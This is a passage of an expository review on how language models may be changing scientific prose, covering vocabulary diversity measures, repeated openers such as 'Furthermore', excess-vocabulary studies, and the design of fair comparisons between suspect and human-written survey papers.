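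Part of the increase seems to come from shorter noun phrases. Among function words, the biggest change from earlier to recent papers was a drop in "of", along with "a", "is" and "are". Kosch and colleagues give the example of "adaptation of the user interface" becoming "user interface adaptation". The shorter phrase drops two of the most common words in English, which makes the text less repetitive. Yule's K, a measure of repetition that depends heavily on such words, fell by 12.7%. Lexical density rose from 58.4% to 61.4%. The abstracts that GPT-4o wrote from whole papers had the same compressed style.

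Kosch and colleagues argue that language models accelerated a change that had already begun. They estimate that the share of long words departed from its earlier trend in 2021 and average word length in 2022, before any author could have used ChatGPT. Their yearly figures support this argument less well for lexical diversity, because most of the rise came after ChatGPT was available. The median MTLD was 93.6 in 2020, 91.8 in 2023 and 128.9 in 2026. The 2026 figure comes from a single meeting, and they treat that year as provisional because some of its measures jumped in ways that might reflect how the publisher produced the files.

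Papers could become more similar to one another even as the language within each becomes more varied. To test this, Kosch and colleagues repeatedly drew 25 papers from each year, kept the first 2,000 words of each, and computed the share of distinct four-word sequences that appeared in at least two papers. This share was 0.37–0.41% in the decade before 2021, 0.42–0.45% in 2021–2025 and 0.39% in 2026. The rise was small, began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it, and had disappeared by 2026, when model use was probably greatest.

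| Study | Texts | Comparison | Measure of diversity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | 823,798 arXiv abstracts | 2023 against the 2014–2022 trend | MATTR, 50-word window | 0.773, against 0.770 predicted |
| *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* | 37,760 full papers in computational linguistics | 2020–2022 against mid-2023 to 2024 | Word entropy, Simpson's D, verb variety | Mixed: higher entropy, less varied verbs |
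| Kosch and colleagues | 14,262 full CHI papers | 2021–2023 against 2024–2026 | MTLD, first 1,500 words | 91.4 before, 108.6 after |

The studies need not contradict one another, because the preprint abstracts stop in 2023, when many authors had just begun to use models, while the CHI papers run to 2026. However, the CHI result comes from one conference, and Bekkerman and colleagues found no significant break in diversity in 2022 across a far larger collection of full papers. None of this evidence suggests a collapse in vocabulary. At most, the vocabulary of published papers has become more varied, by an amount that differs greatly between collections.

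### What before-and-after comparisons can show

Comparing papers from before and after a date can show that average writing changed, when it changed and whether the change was unusual. The trend line in the preprint study and the 37 earlier comparisons in the CHI study are there to show whether the change was unusual. Without them, any slow drift in style would look like an effect of ChatGPT.

A change in topics is the most obvious alternative explanation. In the computational-linguistics papers, the noun "prompt" rose from 169 to 910 uses per million words because researchers began to study prompts. The verb "utilize" rose from 222 to 454 in those papers, and from 257 to 1,906 when GPT-3.5 improved passages whose topics stayed the same. Words that rise in both comparisons are more likely to reflect editing than new subjects.

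To limit the effect of topic, Kosch and colleagues counted only function words. A classifier using these counts could tell whether a CHI paper appeared in 2021–2023 or 2024–2026 with an AUROC of 0.864. The same procedure gave only 0.581 for papers from 2011–2016, split at 2014. The recent change therefore involves style as well as subject matter, but the test cannot identify its cause.

Another problem is that the mix of papers changes. Computer science made up 16% of the preprint sample in 2014 and 44% in 2023, while mathematics fell from 50% to 38%. Suppose computer-science abstracts had an average MATTR of 0.78 and mathematics abstracts 0.75. A shift of ten percentage points from mathematics to computer science would then raise the overall average by 0.003, as much as the excess Bao and colleagues found, without any author writing differently. Their trend line accounts for gradual shifts,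 but the sample grew by 32% in 2023, compared with 8% in 2022, so the mix may have changed more abruptly than the trend line allows for.

New authors raise a similar difficulty. CHI published 637 papers in 2022 and 1,703 in 2026, and many of the additional authors may write differently from established ones. Language models could have contributed to the increase if they help people publish in English who otherwise would not. Following the same authors over time would distinguish the effect of new writers from changes in how existing authors write. Kosch and colleagues did not do this, and Bao and colleagues propose it for future work. CHI also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, about when the change in word length began.

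How researchers prepare the texts can create a false trend. The publisher's permission notice appeared in 20 of the 25 papers in one CHI sample from 2020 but in 6% of the papers from 2019. Such notices made authors' shared phrasing appear to decline until Kosch and colleagues removed them.

Editing by people and software before 2022 complicates the baseline. Publishers sold language editing to non-native speakers, and many authors used Grammarly, which corrects grammar and suggests wording. An author who replaced a paid editor with a chatbot might show little change in vocabulary, so an unchanged average does not prove that few people use models. Someone who could never afford an editor might show a large change after receiving much the same help.

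Translation is even harder to classify. An author may write a complete paper in Chinese and have a model translate it into English, so the argument and evidence are the author's but the model chose nearly every English word. Before 2022 the same author might have used Google Translate or asked a colleague. Bao and colleagues mention translation as a possible reason style changed more in some countries than in others, but they could not identify translated abstracts. They also inferred an author's native language from the country where the author had published most, so a British physicist in Paris would count as a non-native speaker.

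Authors may also pick up wording typical of language models without using a model themselves. Kosch and colleagues cite a study that found words typical of ChatGPT becoming more common in academics' spontaneous speech on podcasts. If academics now use these words when they speak, some will also use them in their papers.

Finally, an average is weak evidence about any single paper. If models had edited one in five of the 2023 preprint abstracts and nothing else had changed, the excess of 0.003 in the overall MATTR would mean a rise of 0.015 in each edited abstract. That is three-quarters of a word per 50-word window, far less than the differences between individual authors.

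## Repeated sentence openers such as "Furthermore"

The second sign that Lin and colleagues reported was successive paragraphs that open with "Furthermore". Unlike type-token ratios and word entropy, this sign depends on where a word appears. But most studies of connectives count the words anywhere in a text. They found that "furthermore" became somewhat more common in preprint abstracts after ChatGPT's release and then less common, while other connectives, such as "additionally", rose far more.

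### Three ways to count a marker

An invented passage of three short paragraphs shows the difference between the counts:

> Filters reduce noise. Furthermore, they cost little.
>
> Furthermore, filters last for years. They need no power.
>
> Furthermore, they are quiet. Some, furthermore, fit in pockets.

The simplest measure is frequency, the number of times the word appears anywhere in the text. Here it is four in 25 words, or 160 per thousand. Some studies instead report the share of papers that contain the word at least once, which counts a paper with one "furthermore" the same as a paper with 40.

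The opener share is the proportion of sentences or paragraphs that begin with the marker. "Furthermore" opens three of the six sentences and two of the three paragraphs. A run is a series of consecutive sentences or paragraphs with the same opener. The last two paragraphs form a run of two.

A paper of 10,000 words and 60 paragraphs that uses "Furthermore" ten times could open ten paragraphs with it, or none. The share of sentences it opens also depends on sentence length. If all ten uses open a sentence, the word opens 2% of sentences when they average 20 words and 2.5% when they average 25.

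A discourse marker's overall frequency may still be a fair guide to how often it opens a sentence. *RATIO* (2026), which uses discourse markers to find pairs of related sentences in scientific papers, reports that markers of the three relations it covers usually open a sentence and are followed by a comma. Overall frequency is a poor guide to how often a marker opens a paragraph, and paragraph openers can rarely be counted directly in the usual data, because most abstracts are a single paragraph and text extracted from PDF files often loses its paragraph breaks. The paragraphs in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* are blocks of five successive sentences.

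A careless search can miss sentence openers entirely. In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms. They had asked ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 to suggest terms typical of language models, and the chatbots listed "furthermore" and "moreover" as overused transitions. The share of articles containing "furthermore" fell from 3.0% in 2021 to 1.5% in 2025, and the share containing "moreover" fell from 3.9% to 2.0%.

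But these shares are implausibly low for full papers. "Thus" appeared in 59% of the 2021 articles, and "furthermore" occurs about 159 times per million words in passages from 2022 computational-linguistics papers, which is more than once in a paper of 8,000 words. A search for only the lower-case word would explain the gap, because it would find "furthermore" mid-sentence but miss "Furthermore" at the start. Thelwall and Kousha do not discuss this possibility. If it is right, their figures show that mid-sentence use of "furthermore" halved, but do not measure its use as an opener.

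### Why word entropy barely registers openers

Take a 10,000-word paper whose other words have an entropy of 9.5 bits. If "Furthermore" makes up a share q of the tokens, the entropy of the whole text is

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q) + 9.5 (1 − q).

The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether a token picked at random is "Furthermore". The last is the uncertainty that remains when it is some other word. Going from five uses to 40 raises q from 0.0005 to 0.004 and lowers H from 9.5015 to 9.4996 bits, a fall of only about 0.002 bits. With 40 uses, "Furthermore" might open two paragraphs in three, which any reader would notice. The 1.9% rise in entropy that Kosch and colleagues found in CHI papers would be about 0.18 bits for this paper, roughly a hundred times the size of that fall.

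The first few extra uses raise the entropy slightly, because making a rare word a little more common makes the distribution more even. In this paper the entropy peaks at about 14 uses and then declines.

Other measures of diversity also fail to detect repeated openers. Extra uses of an opener don't change the TTR if they replace words that still occur elsewhere in the paper, because the number of types stays the same. A 50-word MATTR misses repeated paragraph openers because most paragraphs are longer than 50 words. The low word entropy of the suspect surveys therefore cannot come from their repeated openers.

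### Runs that occur by chance

Two successive paragraphs that open with "Furthermore" look like a mistake or a mechanical habit, but chance alone produces some. Suppose that a paper has 60 paragraphs and that each has a 5% chance of opening with the word, whatever the previous paragraph did. Let aₙ be the probability that n paragraphs contain no run. Either the last paragraph opens with something else, and the n − 1 before it must contain no run, or it opens with "Furthermore", the one before it does not, and the remaining n − 2 must contain no run. So

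aₙ = 0.95 aₙ₋₁ + 0.05 × 0.95 aₙ₋₂,

starting from a₀ = a₁ = 1. After 60 paragraphs the value is 0.87, which means that 13% of such papers, about one in eight, contain at least one run. The probability depends heavily on the opener share and on the length of the paper.

| Share of paragraphs opening with the word | Chance of a run in 60 paragraphs | Chance of a run in 200 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
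| 2% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 13% | 38% |
| 10% | 42% | 84% |

Long surveys will therefore have more runs than short papers, even if their authors write in the same way. Three in a row is much stronger evidence of a habit, because if 5% of paragraphs start with the opener, only about one 60-paragraph paper in 145 would have such a run by chance.

The calculation also assumes that the reader was looking for "Furthermore" in particular. A reader who would also have noticed a repeated "Moreover", "Additionally", "However" or "In addition" has five chances of finding a run. If each of the five opens 2% of paragraphs, 11% of 60-paragraph papers contain a run of at least one of them, compared with 2.3% for "Furthermore" alone.

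Real paragraphs are not independent of each other. Writers tend to avoid a word they notice they have just used, which makes runs rarer than in the table. A literature review that adds one related study after another may have many additive connectives close together, which makes runs more common.

A simple test separates clustering from frequent use. If a marker opens k of a paper's n paragraphs, shuffling the paragraphs at random gives an average of k(k − 1)/n neighbouring pairs that both open with it. This average is 0.1 when the marker opens 3 of 60 paragraphs and 2.2 when it opens 12 of 60. Two such pairs would therefore be unusual in the first paper but ordinary in the second, which is notable instead for opening one paragraph in five with the same word.

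### Excess vocabulary

Researchers can test whether a word has become unusually common by comparing its frequency with the frequency expected from earlier years, much as epidemiologists estimate excess deaths in a pandemic. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to 14.4 million English abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. If a word appears in a share p of the abstracts and its earlier trend predicts a share q, the excess gap is p − q and the excess ratio is p/q.

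The gap is more useful for common words, and the ratio for rare ones. "These" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, while the earlier trend predicted 33%, which gives a gap of 17 percentage points and a ratio of 1.5. "Underscoring" rose from 0.4% of MDPI articles in 2021 to 17.2% in 2025. The gap is again 17 points if the 2021 share is used as the expected value, but the ratio is about 41.

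Kobak and colleagues found 829 words with excess use in at least one year between 2013 and 2024 and sorted them by hand into content words, such as "convolutional", and style words, such as "notably". The excess words during the Covid pandemic were nearly all content words, including "respiratory" and "remdesivir", while those in 2024 were nearly all style words. A new disease or method explains why authors need new nouns but not why they suddenly prefer "intricate", so excess style words are a plausible sign of language model use.

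### "Furthermore" in preprint abstracts

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, tracked "furthermore" and 75 other features of style in 638,937 preprint abstracts. About 403,000 came from arXiv's AI categories, 115,000 from its statistics categories, 38,000 from its quantitative biology categories, and 82,000 from medRxiv, a server for medical preprints. The arXiv abstracts begin in 2015 and the medRxiv abstracts in June 2019, and both sets run to April 2026. The program converted the text to lower case before counting, so the counts don't separate sentence openers from other uses.

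For each word, they calculated the average number of uses per thousand words in every month and computed two measures. The excess is the average difference in 2023 and 2024 between the actual rate and the straight-line trend from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The slope change compares the direction of the trend before and after the release, using all the data to April 2026. It comes from an interrupted time series, a regression with a break at a chosen date:

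y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂I + β₃T,

where y is the word's rate in month t, I is 0 before the break and 1 after it, and T counts the months since the break. The old slope is β₁, any sudden jump at the break is β₂, and the slope change is β₃, so the new slope is β₁ + β₃. To make words comparable, Hubarava and Ineichen divided both measures by the standard deviation of the monthly rates before the break.

A word can have both a positive excess and a negative slope change. Suppose a word held steady at 0.50 uses per thousand words until the break, with a standard deviation of 0.05, then jumped to 0.60 and fell by 0.04 a year. Its average in 2023 and 2024 is about 0.55, so the excess is 0.05, or one standard deviation. Its slope went from zero to −0.04 a year, a change of −0.8 standard deviations a year. The word returns to its old rate after two and a half years, in spring 2025, and falls to 0.46 by April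 2026.

The table gives the results for six connectives. Ranges run from the lowest to the highest figure among the three arXiv fields.

| Word | Excess 2023–24, arXiv | Excess 2023–24, medRxiv | Slope change per year, arXiv | Slope change per year, medRxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| furthermore | 0.64 to 1.11 | −0.03 | −0.87 to −0.53 | −1.06 |
| additionally | 3.34 to 4.95 | 2.31 | −1.60 to −0.60 | −1.00 |
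| notably | 2.11 to 4.78 | 3.04 | −0.14 to 0.45 | 0.86 |
| moreover | −0.51 to −0.31 | −0.18 | −1.54 to −0.81 | −0.59 |
| thus | −1.53 to −0.26 | −0.54 | −1.69 to −0.68 | −0.64 |
| crucially | 0.20 to 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.66 to 1.91 | 0.57 |

"Furthermore" was above its earlier trend in all three arXiv fields in 2023 and 2024, but not on medRxiv. Its slope change was negative everywhere, though it was not statistically significant in quantitative biology after correcting for the number of features tested. If the excess shrank linearly, the word would have returned to its earlier trend in all three arXiv fields by about spring 2025. This estimate is rough because word use seldom changes linearly.

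The excess of "additionally" was four to five times as large in AI and statistics abstracts, and it was significant on medRxiv too. Its slope changes were negative but not significant, so it is less clear whether its use has receded. "Moreover", which means nearly the same, had no significant excess anywhere and then declined relative to its earlier trend. "Crucially" had no significant excess in 2023 and 2024, but its slope turned upwards, so its rise seems to have come later. Treating all such connectives as one sign of machine writing combines words with quite different histories.

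"Furthermore" was never among the words that rose most. In AI abstracts, the excess was 12.9 standard deviations for "delve" and 19.2 for "underscore", compared with 1.1 for "furthermore". These figures are hard to convert into numbers of extra uses. Monthly averages over thousands of abstracts vary little, so one standard deviation can be a small number of extra uses. The averages also vary less in larger collections, which may partly explain why the effects look bigger in AI than in quantitative biology, which has a tenth as many abstracts.

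To check the date, Hubarava and Ineichen refitted some of the regressions with false breaks in January of each year from 2018 to 2021. For "moreover" in AI abstracts, the slope change was −0.17 with a 2018 break and −0.85 with a 2021 break, compared with −1.54 at the true date. They read the smaller changes as a sign that writing was already drifting. But a real break in late 2022 would also change the slope of a line fitted from 2021 onwards, so the false dates may exaggerate the earlier drift.

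### Connectives in edited text

Experiments in which a model edits human text are better evidence of cause than before-and-after comparisons. Shan and colleagues found that "notably" was 27.1 times as frequent in their model-edited texts as in human writing, "consequently" 20.6 times and "additionally" 6.1 times. Models also avoid some connectives, such as "hence", which was only 0.17 times as frequent in the edited texts.

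These are ratios, so they are largest for words that people seldom use. They also combine arXiv abstracts with Reddit stories and how-to guides, in which few people would write "notably". In scientific abstracts, where the word is more common, editing would probably increase its use by a smaller factor. The ratios transfer badly to published papers. For example, "consequently" rose 20-fold in the edited texts, but its excess in AI abstracts was only 0.90, and it had no significant excess in quantitative biology or medicine. Some of the instructions, such as "Group related ideas and use transitions to improve structure", also encouraged connectives.

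*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* reports that when GPT-3.5 revised passages from 2022 papers, "additionally" rose from 141 to 816 uses per million words and "furthermore" from 159 to 418. In a paper of 8,000 words, that is an increase from about one "additionally" to six or seven, and from about one "furthermore" to three. Published papers changed much less, as expected if models had revised only some of the text. "Additionally" rose from 137 uses per million words in 2020–2022 to 281 in mid-2023 to 2024, or from about one use per paper to two.

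The study also suggests how editing creates openers. Human passages had more conjunctions, such as "and", which models often replaced with more complex connectives. An invented example shows the effect:

> The method is fast and it needs little memory.

> The method is fast. Additionally, it requires minimal memory.

The author had already linked the two statements with a conjunction, but not at the start of a sentence. The edited version has an extra sentence that opens with a discourse marker. A model that revises a whole paper this way could introduce many additive openers without adding any new ideas.

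The experiments and the preprints give similar results for the connectives that models avoid. "Hence" was well below its earlier trend in AI abstracts (−1.76) and statistics abstracts (−1.54) in 2023 and 2024, and "thus" also fell. Thelwall and Kousha suspect that such words are disappearing from papers because models learn them less well than equivalents that are also common outside academic writing. Frequent use of "hence" and "thus" may therefore be weak evidence of a human author, though nobody seems to have tested this on individual papers.

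### Why marker words recede

A word that models favour can become less common in papers while the use of models grows, and the best-known example is "delve". *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracks word frequencies in the abstracts of 1.29 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" began to fall in April 2024, shortly after researchers publicly named words typical of ChatGPT. "Significant" and "additionally", which Geng and Trotta had pointed out in a less widely cited paper that spring, kept rising.

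Geng and Trotta conclude that authors learned which words revealed their use of a chatbot and removed them. Another study had suggested that the cause was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta argue that a new model would have had a later effect. The order of events supports them, though a gap of a month or two is weak evidence. Companies also update their chatbots between named releases, and these changes could alter word choice without authors noticing.

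Thelwall and Kousha extend the record to 2025. "Delve" appeared in 0.5% of MDPI articles in 2021, 4.9% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025. Of their 80 terms, 30 were less common in 2025 than in 2024. "Underscore" continued to rise, from 11.7% to 21.0%, although researchers had also named it as typical of models, so publicity alone does not explain which words became less common. The other obvious reason is that newer models use different words, and authors may use several models at once.

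Evidence about how people edit drafts also suggests that deliberate removal is at most a partial explanation. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited a language model's drafts to match their own style. "Exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared about 15 to 30 times in the drafts, and participants removed each only twice. They deleted every "dive" and "endeavor", which were rarer. People seem to delete words that sound odd and leave ordinary ones. "Furthermore" is ordinary in a scientific paper, so it is not obvious that many authors would delete it.

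It is easier to ask a model to avoid certain words than to delete them afterwards. Geng and Trotta had GPT-4o-mini revise abstracts with and without an instruction not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing". The instruction made the words rarer but did not eliminate them. An author could ban "Furthermore" in the same way, and the model would probably switch to another additive connective. A search for "Furthermore" would then find fewer cases, even though just as many sentences might open with a discourse marker.

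The retreat of "furthermore" therefore says little about how many authors use models. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that share from many words at once. If a share β of papers had help from a model, the share of papers containing a marker word is

q = (1 − β) × p(human) + β × p(model),

where p(human) and p(model) are the shares of papers containing the word without and with a model's help. The earlier trend gives an estimate of p(human). Nobody knows p(model), but it cannot exceed 1, so β must be at least

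(q − p(human)) / (1 − p(human)).

For "these", the calculation is (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), so models must have helped with at least 25% of abstracts. A set of marker words gives a tighter bound, because almost every paper that a model has edited contains at least one of them. Holzwarth and colleagues used such sets, chosen from a list of 379 words, and estimated that models had helped with 19% of biomedical papers in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, rising to 89% in December 2025. During those years, the frequency of "furthermore" on medRxiv first followed its trend and then fell below it.

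The estimate assumes that people who write without a model have stayed on their old trend. It is too high if they have picked up the words from what they read, and too low if they now avoid them. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are smaller than the effect of direct editing. Their figures are broadly in line with surveys, including one by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 used models for help with writing.

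They also found that the help is uneven within papers. In samples of 255 words from December 2025, the estimate was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods sections. Discussion sections link arguments, so they probably contain more connectives than Methods sections, whoever writes them. A count of openers over a whole paper therefore depends on how much of it is discussion.

### Connectives in student and second-language writing

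Linguists studied the overuse of connectives long before ChatGPT, mainly in essays by learners of English. In 1996 Sylviane Granger and Stephanie Tyson tested the common belief that French-speaking learners use too many. They found that the learners did not overuse connectives overall compared with native speakers, but did overuse some, underuse others and sometimes misuse them. A text can therefore contain a normal number of connectives and still repeat one of them too often.

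The result also depends on the comparison group. In 2002 Kingsley Bolton, Gerald Nelson and Joseph Hung compared students in Hong Kong and Britain with professional academic writers instead of with each other. Both groups of students overused a wide range of connectives, so inexperienced writers have this habit as well as second-language writers. A doctoral student's first paper might well have more sentences opening with "Furthermore" than a professor's paper, whatever their native languages.

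Both studies show that repeated connectives can come from human writers, which matters because non-native writers are at particular risk of being falsely accused of using AI. Neither study covers published papers, where editors and co-authors remove some of this repetition.

Before language models, second-language writers may have overused connectives but not the other words now associated with models. Holzwarth and colleagues compared papers using 251 marker words, many of them uncommon, such as "exacerbating" and "invaluable". Before 2023, papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers contained far fewer of these words than papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 the words were about equally common in both groups, and estimated model use was 72% for the first group and 37% for the second. An author who once overused "moreover" may now submit text in which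 a model has replaced it with "additionally", so the habits of second-language writers and the patterns of model output are likely to overlap in the same papers.

### Openers in generated text

According to a review by Terčon and Dobrovoljc, two of the earliest comparisons of generated and human text found that generated text had fewer discourse markers but repeated the same ones more. One of them, *AI, write an essay for me* (Herbold and colleagues, 2023), counted the markers in essays by ChatGPT and by students. It started from the list in the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of texts in which linguists have labelled the connectives, and left out words such as "like", "for" and "in", which usually have other functions. The review also mentions a 2025 study in which generated text relied heavily on cohesive devices, so studies do not all agree about frequency.

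A generated text can contain fewer discourse markers than a human one and still repeat them more. Suppose a student's essay uses 30 markers of 15 kinds and a model's essay uses 20 markers of five kinds. The student uses each kind twice on average, and the model uses each four times. A reader would notice the repetition rather than the lower total. Other studies in the review found fewer uses of "but", "because", "although" and "however" in generated text, so additive connectives such as "furthermore" would make up a larger share of the markers that remain.

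These results mostly concern early models and short texts. There seems to be no published count of how often models open sentences or paragraphs with "Furthermore" in full scientific papers, or of how often they use such openers several times in a row. The anecdote that made the sign well known concerns survey papers, for which such counts are missing.

No one appears to have tested why a model would repeat an opener from one paragraph to the next. The model may be copying itself, so that each paragraph that opens with "Furthermore" makes the next more likely to open the same way. This could produce many runs even if the word were rare. If the chance of the opener were normally 5% but rose to 30% after a paragraph that had it, 58% of papers with 60 paragraphs would contain a run, compared with 13% if paragraphs were independent.

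A second possibility is that the content gives the model little choice. A survey that summarises unrelated papers one after another has no contrast or cause to express between them, so only additive connectives fit. People who write such surveys would then repeat openers too. A third possibility is that the repetition comes from how people produce long texts. If a program requests each paragraph separately and asks for smooth transitions, the model may use a safe connective each time without having seen how the previous paragraphs began.

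Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having one model write the same survey with and without access to its earlier paragraphs. Runs should be rarer without access if copying is the cause, and rarer with access if separate requests are the cause. If the content is the cause, human authors summarising the same papers should produce nearly as many runs as the model.

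## Comparing suspect papers with human-written ones

Both signs became well known through one paragraph in a position paper by Lin and colleagues, who argue for a change in practice and don't report an experiment. The "DDoS attack" in the title is a distributed denial of service, in which attackers send a server so many requests that it can no longer answer real users. They argue that machine-written surveys use up the time of readers and reviewers in the same way. Most of their evidence concerns the number of surveys, and only four sentences concern style.

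### The growth in surveys

Lin and colleagues collected 10,063 computer-science papers posted on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 by searching titles for words such as "survey", "review", "overview" and "taxonomy". This search also picks up papers about peer review or code review. The yearly number of surveys grew throughout, and faster from about 2022, as did the number of authors Lin and colleagues call abnormal, meaning those who posted more than three surveys in one month with fewer than two collaborators.

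An open-source detector also gave the surveys higher average scores after 2022, meaning they looked more machine-written. Two other detectors, DeTeCtive and MAGE, showed the same trend. The table shows the growth in their scores from one year to the next.

| Detector | 2020 to 2021 | 2021 to 2022 | 2022 to 2023 | 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive | 23% | 11% | 31% | 42% |
| MAGE | 16% | 19% | 71% | 53% |

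Both scores grew faster after ChatGPT's release, but they had already risen by more than a third between 2020 and 2022, when hardly any authors could have used it. Something else must have raised them too, perhaps a change in survey topics, and it may have continued after 2022.

The reference lists also became more alike. In samples of surveys on similar topics, Lin and colleagues found that two surveys shared under 40% of their references before 2022 and over 60% afterwards, compared with under 1% for two surveys on arbitrary topics. In a separate set of ten recent surveys on one machine-learning topic, the average overlap was 60–70%. They attribute this to a model's tendency to cite the same prominent papers whoever asks it.

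But overlap also depends on how many relevant papers there are to cite. If two authors each pick 80 references at random from 400 relevant papers, they will share 16 on average, or 20%. If the topic is so new that only 120 relevant papers exist, they will share about 53, or 67%, even if neither uses a language model. Lin and colleagues themselves mention more than five surveys of the Model Context Protocol, a recent standard for connecting language models to other software, that appeared within about a month.

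### Four sentences on style

Lin and colleagues used "a simple language model" to measure "the entropy of word distribution" in suspect surveys and in surveys they knew people had written. The suspect surveys often had lower lexical diversity, by which the researchers mean that these papers repeated common phrases more.

They give no entropy values, so the difference could be a twentieth of a bit or a whole bit. Nobody can repeat the measurement from their description, because they also do not say how many papers they compared, how they chose the suspect ones, how they knew that people had written the others, or whether they cut the texts to equal length, as a comparison of entropy requires.

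It isn't clear what they measured. If the simple language model was a table of word frequencies, the result is word entropy. If it was a small neural network, the result may be closer to perplexity, which tends to be lower in generated text even when word entropy is higher. Their explanation of lexical diversity is also confusing, because a paper can reuse whole phrases and still have a varied vocabulary.

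The remark about successive paragraphs that open with "Furthermore" is an anecdote without a count. Lin and colleagues do not say whether they looked for the same pattern in the human surveys, some of which would contain it by chance. The remark also refers to "GPT-written essays", so the paragraphs may not all have come from surveys.

They make only modest claims for lexical diversity and repeated discourse markers. They list both among heuristics for finding surveys that may be machine-generated, and call the automated detection of such signs an interesting area of research. They describe high citation overlap as a reason to look further and "not definitive proof". They propose that conferences and journals respond to a high detector score with a closer review rather than automatic rejection, because detectors sometimes flag human text.

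### Choosing suspects by their repetition

The most important missing detail is how the suspect papers were chosen. People often suspect a survey because it is repetitive. If a researcher then measures how repetitive the suspects are, they will score high because they were chosen for being repetitive, whether or not a machine wrote them.

Suppose, for example, that people wrote 100 surveys and models wrote another 100, and that machine authorship doesn't affect entropy. In each group, 20 repetitive surveys average 8.8 bits and the other 80 average 9.2 bits. A reader marks the 40 repetitive ones as suspects and compares them with 100 older human surveys with the same mix. The older surveys average 0.2 × 8.8 + 0.8 × 9.2, or 9.12 bits. The suspects therefore score 0.32 bits lower, even though people wrote half of them.

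Using a detector to choose the suspect papers helps only partly, since many detectors respond to predictable wording, and stock phrases are predictable. Surveys may also look more machine-written than other papers, whoever writes them. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, tested this on computer-science papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all older than ChatGPT. One of their two methods, Alpha, estimates the share of generated text in a group of papers from the adjectives they use. It put that share at 13.1% for review papers (including surveys and position papers) and 1.9% for other papers, although the true figures must have been close to zero. The other method, a commercial detector called Pangram, flagged none of the papers.

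Elazar and Antoniak therefore corrected Alpha's later estimates. If a method reports a share p, wrongly flags a share f of human papers and misses no generated ones, the true share is

(p − f) / (1 − f).

An estimate of 30% would shrink to 19% for review papers but only to 29% for others. Comparing suspect surveys with ordinary research papers has the same flaw, because part of any difference would come from the kind of paper. The reference set therefore has to consist of surveys too.

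Choosing suspects by their abstracts adds another error. Elazar and Antoniak reran Pangram on the full text of 430 computer-science papers it had flagged from the title and abstract alone. Pangram flagged only 58% of the full texts, and only 33 of 65 among review papers. Authors seem to use models more readily for abstracts than for whole papers, so a study that picked suspects this way might be measuring human prose about half the time.

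Some evidence of machine authorship has little to do with vocabulary. Lin and colleagues searched surveys for phrases that chatbots leave behind, such as "as an AI language model" and "my knowledge cutoff", and found several. They also searched for "as of September 2021", which is weaker evidence because a person could easily write it about a data set. Another way to find suspect papers is to start from the list of authors who posted several surveys in a month. Both methods select careless or hurried authors, whose papers may be more repetitive than those of people who revise a model's output, so the results would apply only to careless or hurried use.

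### Could both findings be true?

In most controlled experiments with recent models, generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text. The suspect surveys may still have had a less varied vocabulary, and several explanations could reconcile the two results.

The suspect surveys may have a poorer vocabulary because older models wrote them. If Lin and colleagues drew their suspects from the papers they had collected, the surveys date from 2024 or earlier, so GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries may have written much of the text. But this explains the difference only if GPT-3.5 had a poor vocabulary, and the essays that Kendro and colleagues studied suggest that it did not.

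Length may matter more, because the experiments mostly used abstracts and short essays, while a survey can run to tens of thousands of words. A model that writes one section at a time may define the same terms again in each. The only evidence so far on whole generated papers suggests the opposite, since Li and colleagues found far more distinct words in them than in human-written ones. But those papers described experiments, and a survey gives a model many more occasions to repeat a definition.

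Repeated phrases better explain the lower diversity. A model with a varied vocabulary can still restate the same claim in several sections, and Lin and colleagues seem to have seen this, since they describe the lower diversity as repeated phrases.

The measurement could have been closer to perplexity, or the suspect papers could have been chosen because they were repetitive. Either would produce the reported result even if human and generated surveys did not differ in vocabulary. The result is reported in four sentences without numbers, which is too little evidence to overturn experiments in which researchers knew who wrote each text.

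### Designing a fair comparison

A sound study would begin with papers whose origin is documented. The simplest way to get these is to have several current models write surveys and keep the prompts and drafts. To study surveys that people post, researchers would need evidence of origin that does not depend on style, such as the authors' disclosure or an earlier draft.

Each suspect paper should be compared with a human-written survey from before November 2022, on the same topic, by authors with similar experience and a similar command of English. The date and the topic can conflict, because some topics, such as the Model Context Protocol, are newer than that. One solution is to study only topics that already had a literature by then. Another is to use later surveys whose authors can show, from saved versions, how they wrote them.

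The next step is to remove reference lists, formulas and tables from every paper by the same rules, and to take the same number of words from each. Four 1,000-word samples from fixed points in the text would be enough to compare vocabulary. Detecting repetition between sections needs a longer sample, such as the first 8,000 words of both papers in a pair.

Researchers should choose the measures and their settings before they see any results. With ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Entropy or MATTR could measure vocabulary, but researchers need to count openers separately.

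Finally, a permutation test shows how easily chance could have produced the difference. The following invented figures are the word entropies, in bits, of six pairs of surveys, each cut to 4,000 words.

| Pair | Human survey | Machine-written survey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.4 | 9.1 | −0.3 |
| B | 9.2 | 9.0 | −0.2 |
| C | 9.5 | 9.3 | −0.2 |
| D | 9.1 | 9.0 | −0.1 |
| E | 9.3 | 9.4 | +0.1 |
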